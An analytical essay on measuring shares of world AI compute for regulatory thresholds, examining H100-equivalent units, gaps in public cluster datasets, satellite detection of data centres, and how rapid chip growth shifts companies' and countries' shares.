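Even with an exact count of chips, the total would depend on the unit chosen. H100e compares chips by their manufacturers' stated peak 8-bit speeds. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy but considers operations per second the most useful single measure, because the chips are made to perform operations. Using 16-bit speeds usually gives the same ratios, since most chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. One exception is the Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, which counts as 0.26 of an H100 at its reported 8-bit speed and about 0.35 at its reported 16-bit speed.

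Peak speed doesn't measure how quickly a chip reads from memory. When a chatbot answers a question, its chips repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and they often wait for that data instead of calculating. To comply with export rules, Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about a seventh of the H100's but kept its memory fast. The database counts an H20 as 0.15 H100e, although it performs about as well as an H100 on some inference tasks (running a finished model).

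Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to 224,000 H100e. If each counted as one H100 instead, China's legally bought and domestically made compute would rise from 1.2 million to about 2.5 million H100e. The world total would grow to 21.3 million, and China's share would almost double, from 6 to 11.6 per cent. A company with 300,000 H20s would go from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent of the world total, crossing a 1 per cent threshold without buying any more chips. This calculation re-rates only the H20. A proper inference unit would have to re-rate every chip, and the results would vary with the model the chips were running.

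US export controls use another unit, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers processed. Using it would not solve this problem, because the H20 scores 2,368 and the H100 about 15,800, again a ratio of 0.15. IFP, an American think tank, compares chips on both this measure and inference performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the country's chips in H100e but warns that operations per second are an incomplete measure.

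How much useful work a chip does also depends on software and networking, not just its peak speed. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave them idle, and poorly developed software can waste much of a chip's capacity. An owner with a million H100e on one well-connected campus has the same share of world compute as an owner with a million spread across a hundred small clusters, but only the first could easily use all its chips on one model.

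Other possible units would rank owners differently again. Each row below describes a stock worth 1 million H100e, using the chip specifications and prices in Epoch AI's data:

| Chip | Number of chips | Maximum power of the chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,000,000 | 700 MW | $25 billion |
| Nvidia B200 | 396,000 | 475 MW | $15 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,484,000 | 742 MW | $6 billion |
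| Nvidia H20 | 6,690,000 | 2,670 MW | $80 billion |

The costs are not strictly comparable, because the Trainium2 figure is what Amazon pays its suppliers and the Nvidia figures are what customers pay. A threshold based on power would give a company with H100s a share nearly 50 per cent larger than a company with the same peak speed in B200s. This would favour companies with the newest chips, which is an odd result for a law concerned with the most capable developers.

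H100e is the best of these units for a law aimed at training, where arithmetic speed matters most. It is less suitable if legislators also want to limit or monitor how widely companies can run finished models, because it makes H20 owners' capacity to run them look much smaller than it is.

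## What public data leave out, and how that distorts shares

Chipmakers' accounts give a rough total for the world's AI compute, but they rarely show who ended up with the chips. An analyst can instead collect what owners, governments and journalists have published about individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 paper behind the GPU Clusters dataset, did this for more than 500 machines and estimated that its list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025.

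A small sample can still give the right shares, as an opinion poll does, if it misses the same proportion of everyone's compute, but the coverage tests show that this sample's coverage was uneven.

### How the researchers built the list

The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day steps. They also searched country by country for each year. GPT-4o read the more than 20,000 websites they found and extracted the names of machines and their chip counts. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They added machines from Top500, a long-running public ranking of supercomputers, and from reports of large training runs. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for machines in China and Hong Kong.

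The resulting database had 825 entries. The researchers left out 99 that fell outside their definition, mostly because they were too small, and 92 possible duplicates. They also removed 36 that might have been spread over several sites, 15 with weak evidence and 113 that were only planned. That left 470 for the analysis.

Some of these exclusions removed chips that probably exist. Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 but did not say whether each was on a single campus, so the researchers did not count them. They thought the Chinese developer DeepSeek owned 30,000 H20s but could not tell whether these were all in one place. They also identified two machines belonging to Tencent, another Chinese company, but did not find out which chips they used or how fast they were. These exclusions made sense in a study of the size of single machines. But a company's share of world compute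 does not depend on whether its chips are in one place, so a regulator would have to count many of the machines the researchers excluded.

### How much the list missed

The first test compared the dataset's count of each chip type with public estimates of the total made by the end of 2024.

| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
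| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |

The published range for the H100 and H200 is slightly higher than the counts beside it imply, since 830,000 is 18 to 33 per cent of estimated production. The production estimates are also rough. The TPU figure is based on a report that Google made about 2 million in 2023 and an assumption that it made the same number in 2024.

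Across all chip types, the dataset had 1.2 million chips out of an estimated 9.6 to 13.1 million, or 9 to 12.5 per cent. It probably covers a higher percentage of computing power, because it includes a larger share of the fast chips. By the dataset's figures, an A100 has about a third of the H100's 16-bit speed, and a TPU v4, the most common TPU on the list, has a little over a quarter.

Part of the difference between chips may come from how the researchers searched. They looked for "H100 cluster", "A100 cluster" and "V100 cluster" by name but ran no such search for TPUs, and they acknowledge that this may have slightly raised their coverage of the three Nvidia chips.

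IDC, a market-research firm, estimates China's entire 16-bit computing power, which allows a check on the dataset's coverage there. The dataset contained 14 per cent of IDC's total in 2020, 12 per cent in 2021, 13 per cent in 2022, 10 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024. True coverage was probably a little higher, because IDC's total includes equipment too small for the dataset. Changes in coverage can make such data misleading about trends. Chinese computing power in the dataset grew 3.5-fold in 2024, while IDC's total grew only 1.7-fold, and the rest of the apparent growth came from better coverage.

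The last test checked whether the dataset included the machines behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. It had a plausible machine for 12 of them, and the researchers found public confirmation for nine. Among the 25, all three of Meta's models and both of xAI's had a match, though one of xAI's was unconfirmed. Of the seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, only GPT-4 had one. Both companies mainly rent their computing power, so any machine they use is likely to be listed under a cloud company's name, if it is listed at all. A law that assigned chips to the company controlling them would depend on the information that public sources most often lack.

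### When missing data distort a share

Let c be a company's compute and C the world total, so that its true share is c ÷ C. Suppose a dataset records a fraction a of the company's compute and a fraction A of the world's. The dataset then contains a × c for the company and A × C for the world:

measured share = (a × c) ÷ (A × C) = true share × (a ÷ A)

The error depends on the company's own coverage divided by the average coverage. Take a company that really has 2 per cent of world compute, and a dataset that covers 15 per cent of the world's chips:

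| Coverage of the company | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 45% | 6.0% |
| 15% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 0% | 0% |

If the dataset records the same fraction of the company's chips as of all chips, the company's measured share is correct, even though the dataset misses 85 per cent of the total. If it recorded only a twentieth of the company's chips, the measured share would fall below a 1 per cent threshold and the company would escape its duties.

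Low coverage makes the figures less stable, because one large machine can then make up much of the recorded total. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, provided about a sixth of the computing power in the dataset. If the world's stock tripled during 2025 and chips take three months to install, very roughly 6.7 million H100e were in operation at that time, and Colossus held about 3 per cent of them. Its share was higher in the dataset because the dataset recorded all of Colossus but only about 18 per cent of the world total (3 per cent ÷ 0.18 is about 17 per cent).

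The cancellation also fails if the regulator takes the numerator and denominator from different sources. If companies must declare all their chips, but the regulator divides each declaration by the total in a public list that covers 18 per cent of the world's compute, every share will appear to be more than five times its true size. In March 2025 a company with about 12,000 H100s would have appeared to hold 1 per cent of the world's compute, when 1 per cent was actually about 67,000 H100s.

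A company's share comes out too small if the regulator counts only those of the company's chips that appear in public sources but takes the world total from chip sales. If the company holds 2 per cent of world compute and public sources cover 15 per cent of that, its share appears to be 0.3 per cent. The sales estimate fills the gaps in the world total but not those in the company's figure.

In principle, a regulator could correct a measured share by multiplying it by A ÷ a. But calculating a requires the company's true total, and a regulator that had that total would not need the dataset. The correction also fails for a company missing from the dataset, because its measured share is zero and stays zero when multiplied.

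### Eight companies and a 10 per cent cut-off

The researchers compared their chip counts for eight companies with public claims, mostly from press reports and analysts, about how many chips each had at the end of 2024. The example below shows how far uneven coverage could change the list of regulated companies if these eight were the whole world. It uses a cut-off of 10 per cent because there are so few companies. Each coverage figure is one chip count divided by the other, and Microsoft's is the lower of two estimates.

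| Company | Claimed chips | In the dataset | Coverage | Share of claimed total | Share of dataset total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 475,000 | 118,000 | 25% | 22.7% | 34.7% |
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% | 16.7% | 43.8% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% | 14.8% | 2.4% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 0 | 0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
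| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 33% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| All eight | 2,090,000 | 340,000 | 16% | 100% | 100% |

The dataset puts Meta, Microsoft and CoreWeave above 10 per cent, while the public claims put Microsoft, Meta, ByteDance and Tencent above it. A regulator using the dataset would have mistakenly placed duties on CoreWeave and missed both Chinese companies. The formula explains the difference. Meta's coverage was 2.6 times the average, which raised its share from 16.7 to 43.8 per cent, and CoreWeave's was twice the average, which doubled its share.

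Lowering the cut-off would not have solved the problem. A 1 per cent cut-off would also have captured ByteDance and Google in the dataset, but Tencent, Amazon and Apple would have stayed below any cut-off, however low.

The public claims are only a rough standard of comparison. Nobody has verified them, as the researchers point out, and some are calculations rather than claims. Microsoft's number is based on the assumption that the company kept a 19 per cent share of Nvidia's sales, and it could be as high as 855,000 chips. The eight would then have 2.47 million chips in total, and Tencent's share would fall to 9.3 per cent. The revised estimate for Microsoft would therefore take Tencent out of the regulated group, even though Tencent's own number of chips had not changed.

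Meta's figure is also doubtful. Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy about 340,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that year, but according to Epoch AI it never confirmed that it had done so. Omdia estimated the number at 224,000. If those were all the chips Meta had, its share would be 11.4 per cent, or 9.6 per cent with the high estimate for Microsoft. Meta had also bought chips in earlier years, so its real share was probably higher.

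CoreWeave's entry is inconsistent. The paper gives coverage of 22.8 per cent, but 57,000 is 32.6 per cent of the 175,000 chips that the same table lists for the company. The lower percentage comes from dividing by 250,000, CoreWeave's total number of GPUs. The filing for CoreWeave's stock-market listing also gives 250,000, and Epoch AI later used it to conclude that nearly all the chips the company added in 2023 and 2024 were H100s or H200s. With 250,000 chips, CoreWeave would have 11.5 per cent of the claimed total and would be above the cut-off, though it would fall back to 9.8 per cent with the high estimate for Microsoft.

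These are counts of chips, and some chips are much faster than others. The numbers for ByteDance and Tencent cover the whole Hopper generation and probably include many H20s, which are much slower than H100s. If all of Tencent's chips were H20s, they would equal only about 35,000 H100s, and its share would drop from 11 per cent to below 2 per cent.

The largest distortion comes from excluding Google's TPUs, which gives Google the smallest share of the eight companies. If Google had 4 million TPUs, each as fast as a TPU v4, they would add the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s to its total and raise its share from 8 to 39 per cent. ByteDance's share would then fall to 9.8 per cent, and the companies above the cut-off would be Google, Microsoft and Meta. Which companies exceed the cut-off therefore depends on the source and on which chips are counted, although Microsoft does in every case,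 with a share of at least 15 per cent.

### Shares of countries and sectors

The researchers did not publish company shares because they judged that uneven coverage made breakdowns by company and chip type too unreliable. They limited their analysis to countries and to the split between private and public owners, where they argue the results hold despite the low coverage. Epoch AI, which maintained the dataset, also describes the overall distribution as "broadly representative".

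The argument is strongest for the split between private and public owners. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 per cent. Governments publish more about their machines, so the dataset probably covers public owners better than average and overstates their share. If their coverage were twice the average, their true share in 2025 would be 7.5 per cent. Correcting this bias would therefore strengthen the conclusion that companies now own most of the computing power.

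The country shares are less certain. The dataset gives the United States about 75 per cent of computing power in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. The researchers think these shares are reliable because the dataset covered between 10 and 20 per cent of computing power both in China and worldwide, but that range allows a large error. If Chinese coverage were 20 per cent and worldwide coverage 10 per cent, China's true share would be 7.5 per cent, and if those coverage figures were reversed, it would be 30 per cent.

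IDC's figures provide a partial check. Its total for China at the end of 2024 equals about 730,000 H100s in 16-bit speed, or 11 per cent of the roughly 6.7 million H100e that manufacturers had sold by then. This supports the order of magnitude of the 15 per cent figure but suggests that it was too high. The researchers found no reliable total for any other country. China's share in their dataset rose from about 20 per cent at the start of 2019 to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022, but they could not tell whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

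The comparison also depends on the number format. The Chinese machines in the dataset had 21 per cent as much computing power as the American ones when measured by 16-bit speed, but 13 per cent when measured in H100e. The figure drops because a chip without a faster 8-bit mode scores half as well against an H100 on the second measure as on the first.

Epoch AI later used a different method and estimated a much lower share for China. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. This figure measures ownership, whereas the dataset records where machines are located, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Epoch AI's figure also excludes smuggled chips, which would raise it to about 9 per cent at the median estimate. Even so, a national threshold of 10 per cent would have included China under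 one method and excluded it under the other. The data are good enough to show that the United States is far ahead, but not to determine whether a country near a threshold is above or below it.

### Why some owners publish and others keep quiet

Coverage differs between owners mainly because they have different reasons to disclose where chips are installed. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many customers, and publicizing a successful installation helps them attract more. The dataset covers H100s and MI300s about equally well. Google had no outside buyers of TPUs, so it lacked this reason to disclose their locations. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also lacked it for the chips they designed for themselves, and very few of those chips appear in the dataset.

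Cloud companies attract attention from investors and customers by announcing their largest machines. They have little reason to describe smaller ones, and a full account would show competitors how much capacity they have. The Top500 ranking relies on voluntary submissions, and to enter, an owner must interrupt paying work to run a test designed for scientific computing. Many companies write a promotional blog post instead, and some give only vague numbers. Amazon, for example, advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s, so researchers have to guess the exact number.

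Business models account for other differences in what companies disclose. CoreWeave is publicly traded and does little except rent out AI chips, so its reports to investors show roughly how many it has. It had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later. Epoch AI used these reports to estimate CoreWeave's holding at the end of 2025, with a narrow 90 per cent interval of 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. No comparable evidence exists for dozens of smaller cloud companies, which together with other unnamed buyers own roughly a quarter of the world's Nvidia compute. Tesla would also be among the unnamed buyers if it had not told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100e for training.

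Chinese owners have had the strongest reasons to keep their supercomputers secret. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers frequently led to American sanctions. Fearing military use, the US government put the manufacturers Sugon and Phytium and several national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to Top500. US export controls on AI chips that October gave any owner of smuggled chips a further reason for secrecy. When Chinese owners do publish, they often omit the type and number of chips. Some report a single total for several campuses or give the number of server racks, which researchers cannot easily convert into a number of chips.

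Attention from researchers can make owners more secretive. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the public version of the dataset conceals the names of Chinese machines and rounds their figures to one significant digit. Epoch AI did this after reports that American think tanks' use of Chinese sources had made China less open. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* adds that some Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports were later redacted or replaced with malware. Rounding protects the sources but makes the figures less accurate. For example, a site with 14,900 chips would appear as 10,000, an error of about a third.

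### If publishing led to legal duties

All this evidence comes from a time when American companies could publish their chip counts without legal consequences. A threshold that relied on public data would change that, because a company a little above the cut-off could avoid its duties by disclosing slightly less. Suppose a company holds 1.5 per cent of world compute and its coverage in public data matches the average. If it stops publishing and its coverage falls by half, its measured share falls to about 0.75 per cent, below a 1 per cent threshold.

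When a company publishes nothing, the measured shares of the others would also rise, because shares always add up to 100 per cent. If Meta and Microsoft had published nothing, the dataset would have contained only 73,000 chips for the eight companies in the example. CoreWeave's share would have been 78 per cent. Google and ByteDance, with 8,000 recorded chips each, would have had 11 per cent each and crossed the 10 per cent cut-off without buying any more chips. Companies that publish data would take on duties because others did not publish, which would give them a reason to stop publishing too.

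The only direct evidence of what owners do when disclosure has legal consequences comes from China, and it supports part of this prediction. Owners stopped contributing to Top500 after their announcements led to sanctions. The number of Chinese machines the researchers could find also fell in 2021 and 2022, but it rose again in 2024, and the researchers' coverage of China's total computing power never dropped below 10 per cent. Determined researchers with the right language skills could still find much of what they had found before. They keep their method secret so that it keeps working, but a regulator would struggle to keep its method secret if a company challenged its figures in court.

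The comparison with sanctions probably exaggerates the risk that a mild law would lead owners to hide their compute. An owner on the Entity List may lose access to the chips it needs, whereas a company with a reporting duty only has to fill in a form. Few firms would give up publicity that attracts customers and investors to avoid that. They would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet if a licensing duty could delay a training run. CoreWeave could hardly hide its size under either kind of law, because it must report to its shareholders. A private company that builds for its own use could hide far more, so public data would miss more of some owners' compute than others', which would distort shares. A regulator could avoid depending on publicity by requiring every large owner to report, but it would first need a way to find them.

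### Finding data centres without the owner's help

Epoch AI has since replaced the GPU Clusters dataset with one that depends less on what owners choose to announce. Its researchers look for data centres in satellite images and local government records. Modern AI data centres are hard to disguise because they need cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and usually an electrical substation. In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and power. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched images of the area and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

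The researchers estimate how much power the computers use from the number and size of the cooling units, then use that figure to estimate how many chips are inside. They expect about 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when they misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

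Coverage has improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the database began with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that by September 2026 it had 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent. The estimate for 6 November was 45 per cent, but its 90 per cent interval ran from 30 to 78 per cent.

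The new database is still uneven, for different reasons. Most of its sites are in the United States. Many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing, and together they could hold a lot of compute. One of Amazon's standard buildings can contain tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling equipment outside. A company with a few enormous campuses is therefore easier to measure than one with the same number of chips in ordinary buildings.

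Suppose a company holds 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, all of it at two well-known sites. A database that includes both sites but covers only 45 per cent of the world's compute would put the company's share at 6.7 per cent. If the true coverage were 30 per cent, the measured share would be 10 per cent; at 78 per cent coverage, it would be 3.8 per cent. For this company, a regulator would get a better estimate by dividing the chips at the two sites by a world total estimated from chip sales, because it has already found all the company's chips. For a company with hundreds of small sites, the same calculation would give too low a share, because the regulator would miss some of the sites.

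The two sources are not fully independent, because when the researchers do not know which chips are in a building, they infer the type from Epoch AI's estimates of what its owner had recently bought. If those estimates have the wrong mix of chips, the site estimates will repeat the error, so agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than it seems.

Satellite images also don't show who rents a site, and AI developers often keep secret what they rent at a particular site. The researchers may know that a campus holds 300,000 H100e and belongs to Amazon, yet be unable to say whether Anthropic rents all of them, half or none.

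## How fast shares change as chip production grows

A regulator's figure for a company's share of world compute can be out of date within a few months, because chipmakers add to the world total so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, reaching about 20 million H100 equivalents by December. At that rate, a company had to triple its own holding that year to keep the same share.

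### The growth of the world stock

The estimated growth rate of AI computing capacity depends on the period. Using data from January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90 per cent interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. It fitted this trend to the compute sold each quarter, not to the accumulated stock. Its October 2026 estimate is a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. The older trend includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

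Sales growth may be slowing, but Epoch AI warns that the evidence is not statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

Growth in the stock of chips follows growth in sales with a delay. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, manufacturers sold about 13.3 million that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add 33 million and bring the stock to about 53 million, 2.7 times the previous year's. If sales grew at the same rate for another year, the stock would grow 2.6 times. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a consistent figure in a November 2026 headline, 2.6 times growth in compute capacity over the past year, without specifying whether this means stock or sales. Threefold growth therefore describes 2025 fairly well but is probably a little high for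 2026.

The same headline gives growth of 4.6 times for "agentic inference capacity", the ability to run models that carry out long tasks. If a law measured shares in that unit, the world total would grow faster.

### Own growth divided by world growth

Suppose a company's compute grows by a factor of g in a year and the world's grows by a factor of G. Its new share is:

(g × c) ÷ (G × C) = old share × (g ÷ G)

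A company's share is multiplied by g ÷ G each year. A company that doubles its compute while the world total triples loses a third of its share, even though it can train models twice as large in the same time.

A company that buys no new chips has g equal to 1. If world compute triples each year, the company's share halves in 7.6 months, the time the world total takes to double. If it held 300,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 1.5 per cent of the world total, it would fall below a 1 per cent threshold after about four and a half months. Its machines could still perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation, nine times California's threshold.

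A 1 per cent cut-off would rise from 200,000 to 600,000 H100e in a year. A company starting at the cut-off would have to acquire another 400,000 H100e to stay there. Buying that much compute in Nvidia B300 chips would cost about $6.8 billion, at Epoch AI's assumed price of $43,000 per chip.

The regulator can also create an error by comparing figures from different dates. If world compute triples each year, it grows by a factor of √3, or 1.73, in six months. Dividing a company's current holding by a world total from six months earlier therefore makes its share 73 per cent too high, so a company with 0.6 per cent of the world's compute appears to have just over 1 per cent.

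These results depend on the growth rate:

| World growth per year | Time for a company that buys nothing to lose half its share | 1% cut-off after one year, starting from 200,000 H100e | Overstatement from a six-month-old world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 9.1 months | 500,000 | 58% |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 600,000 | 73% |
| 3.3 times | 7.0 months | 660,000 | 82% |

A six-month delay is realistic. When Epoch AI published its estimates of developers' compute in September 2026, the latest figures were for December 2025, nine months earlier. Dividing a developer's September holding by the December world total would have roughly doubled its apparent share, even at the lower growth rate of 2.5 times a year.

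A regulator can avoid most of this error by using figures from the same earlier date for both the company and the world. The result is the correct share for that date, and it becomes inaccurate only to the extent that the company has since grown faster or slower than the world. If the company's compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, a six-month-old share is about 13 per cent too low.

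### New chips and old chips

A company's share of newly sold chips changes as soon as it buys more or less than usual. Its share of the stock moves more slowly, because the stock includes everything it and others bought before. If n is the company's share of the year's new chips and G is the growth of the world stock, then:

new share of stock = (old share ÷ G) + n × (1 − 1 ÷ G)

The formula assumes that nobody retires any chips. If the world stock triples each year, two-thirds of the chips at the end of a year are less than a year old. At that rate, a company that has 1 per cent of the stock and starts taking 3 per cent of new chips sees its share rise to 1.5 per cent after one quarter, 2.3 per cent after a year and 2.8 per cent after two years. If the world stock grew only 1.5 times a year, the company's share would be 1.7 per cent after the first year.

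This makes purchases an early but noisy sign that a company is about to cross a threshold. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled to about 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Voronoi's figures imply total sales of 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then grew at a rate of 2.5 times a year, TPUs went from about 14 per cent of new compute to 22 per cent in one quarter. Their share of the whole stock would have risen by only about one percentage point, from 17.5 to 18.6 per cent, assuming that first-quarter shipments matched those of the second.

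A regulator that used a single quarter's purchases could bring a company under the law because of one large delivery and release it three months later. A full year's purchases would vary less, but the regulator would take longer to notice a real change.

### Shifts among companies

The five hyperscalers' combined share of the world stock rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. By the share formula, their holdings grew about 7 per cent faster per year than the world total. Epoch AI's sales data imply that the world stock grew from about 2.5 million to 20 million H100e over this period, so the other owners' combined holding grew more than sixfold, from roughly 0.9 million to 5.8 million H100e, even as their share fell.

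The starting figure is the less reliable of the two. Epoch AI says its ownership data are less complete before 2023, and it has no sales data before 2024 for Amazon's, AMD's or Huawei's chips. Including Amazon's earlier chips would raise the hyperscalers' starting share, while including Huawei's would lower it.

OpenAI's compute grew much faster, from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold rise in two years, but OpenAI gained share in only one of them. In 2024 its compute grew about 3.7 times while the recorded world stock grew about fourfold, from 1.6 million to 6.7 million H100e. In 2025 it grew 4.5 times against threefold for the world, which raised OpenAI's compute from about 5.8 per cent of all chips sold to 8.7 per cent. (The same holding was 10.9 per cent of the chips in operation.)

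OpenAI rounded the power capacities behind these estimates to 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 and 0.6 for 2024. The actual increase could be anywhere from about twofold to fourfold, so OpenAI may have lost or gained some share in 2024. Its compute also grew faster than Epoch AI's estimate if it received new chips earlier than Nvidia's other customers, because the estimate assumes it had the same mix of chips as they did.

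Revisions to the data can change a company's measured share even when nobody has bought or sold a chip. For example, Epoch AI revised its figure for TPU compute upward by 36 per cent. Without that revision, Google's share at the end of 2025 would be 21 per cent instead of 25 per cent. A regulator that compared shares calculated before and after the revision could mistake the correction for rapid expansion. To measure a trend, it has to recalculate the earlier shares using the revised data.

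### China's rise and fall

In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, China's share of the listed supercomputers' performance rose from about 20 per cent at the start of 2019 to 40 per cent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 per cent by March 2025. The researchers doubted the peak because low and uneven coverage could have produced it. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. If Chinese owners became more secretive after 2022, part of the later fall may also come from machines missing from the data.

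Even if the fall in China's share was real, its compute need not have shrunk. Going from 40 to 15 per cent in a little over three years means the share fell each year by about 27 per cent of its previous level. If the total had tripled every year, China's compute would still have more than doubled annually.

Estimates of chip ownership also show a decline in China's share. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter drawing on reporting by the New York Times, puts Chinese companies' holdings at about 244,000 H100e at the beginning of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025. Their holdings grew nearly fivefold, while the world stock grew at least eightfold. China's share would therefore have fallen from between 10 and 15 per cent, depending on the starting date, to about 6 per cent. Including smuggled chips raises the later figure to about 9 per cent at the median estimate, which is still a decline.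 At the highest estimate it is about 14 per cent, in which case the share may not have fallen.

Customs records give a third measure. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made there. These figures cover the whole period, so they do not show whether China's share is rising or falling. Chinese production is unlikely to reverse the decline soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

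### Two developers with a fifth of the world's compute

In May 2026, Epoch AI used what it called a "naïve illustration" to show how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic could come to dominate AI compute. Suppose the two start with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent within five:

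20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 ≈ 84%

The starting share is reasonable. Epoch AI's later median estimates give the two developers 2.93 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18 per cent of the chips in operation.

The growth rates are the difficulty, because the world total includes the two developers' compute. If they hold 20 per cent of the total and quadruple their compute in a year, everyone else's must grow 2.75 times for the total to triple. As the two developers' share rises, everyone else's compute must grow more slowly to keep the total only tripling. The table compares Epoch AI's scenario with one in which everyone else's compute continues to grow 2.75 times a year.

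| Years from start | Two developers' share if the world total triples each year | Growth left for everyone else in the following year | Two developers' share if everyone else keeps growing 2.75 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.75 times | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 2.6 times | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.4 times | 35% |
| 3 | 47% | 2.1 times | 43% |
| 4 | 63% | 1.3 times | 53% |
| 5 | 84% | None: the scenario breaks down | 62% |

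To reach 84 per cent, the two developers would have to take nearly all the new chips in the fifth year, leaving Google, Meta, China and every other user with growth of only 30 per cent. If the others keep growing at their initial rate, the two still end up with most of the world's compute, but the world total has to grow faster, by about 3.4 times in the fifth year. Epoch AI expects either the leading developers' growth to slow towards the industry's or total chip production to accelerate.

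### The evidence from 2026

The first year of the scenario is plausible. Third-party forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, up from 3.3 gigawatts combined a year earlier. OpenAI's compute per gigawatt had been rising by about a third a year. If that rate holds for both, their compute would grow between 4 and 4.8 times in 2026. If world compute grows 2.7 times, their share would rise from 18 per cent to between 28 and 33 per cent, slightly ahead of the scenario.

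The evidence from spending is more mixed. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the early months of the year, so three times the money would rent only about 2.3 times as many hours on the same chips. Newer chips offset this, because they deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of the chips purchased each quarter has risen about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. If OpenAI got the full benefit of that improvement and had fixed its prices before the rental increase, its budget would buy about 4.5 times as much compute. Anthropic's spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI cited reports that it would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

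The outlook for 2027 is less favourable to the scenario. OpenAI internally forecast that it would have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow 2.5 times a year from 2025, and its compute about 3.3 times a year. That is well below fourfold, but OpenAI would still gain share if the world total grew only 2.6 times a year.

The developers have signed contracts to keep expanding. Anthropic will have access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. If the two companies' combined compute grew fourfold a year until then, it would reach 64 times its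 2025 level. Even if compute per gigawatt rose by a third every year, they would need about 90 gigawatts. The Broadcom arrangement would supply less than a quarter of that, and the rest would have to come from Nvidia, Amazon and other suppliers.

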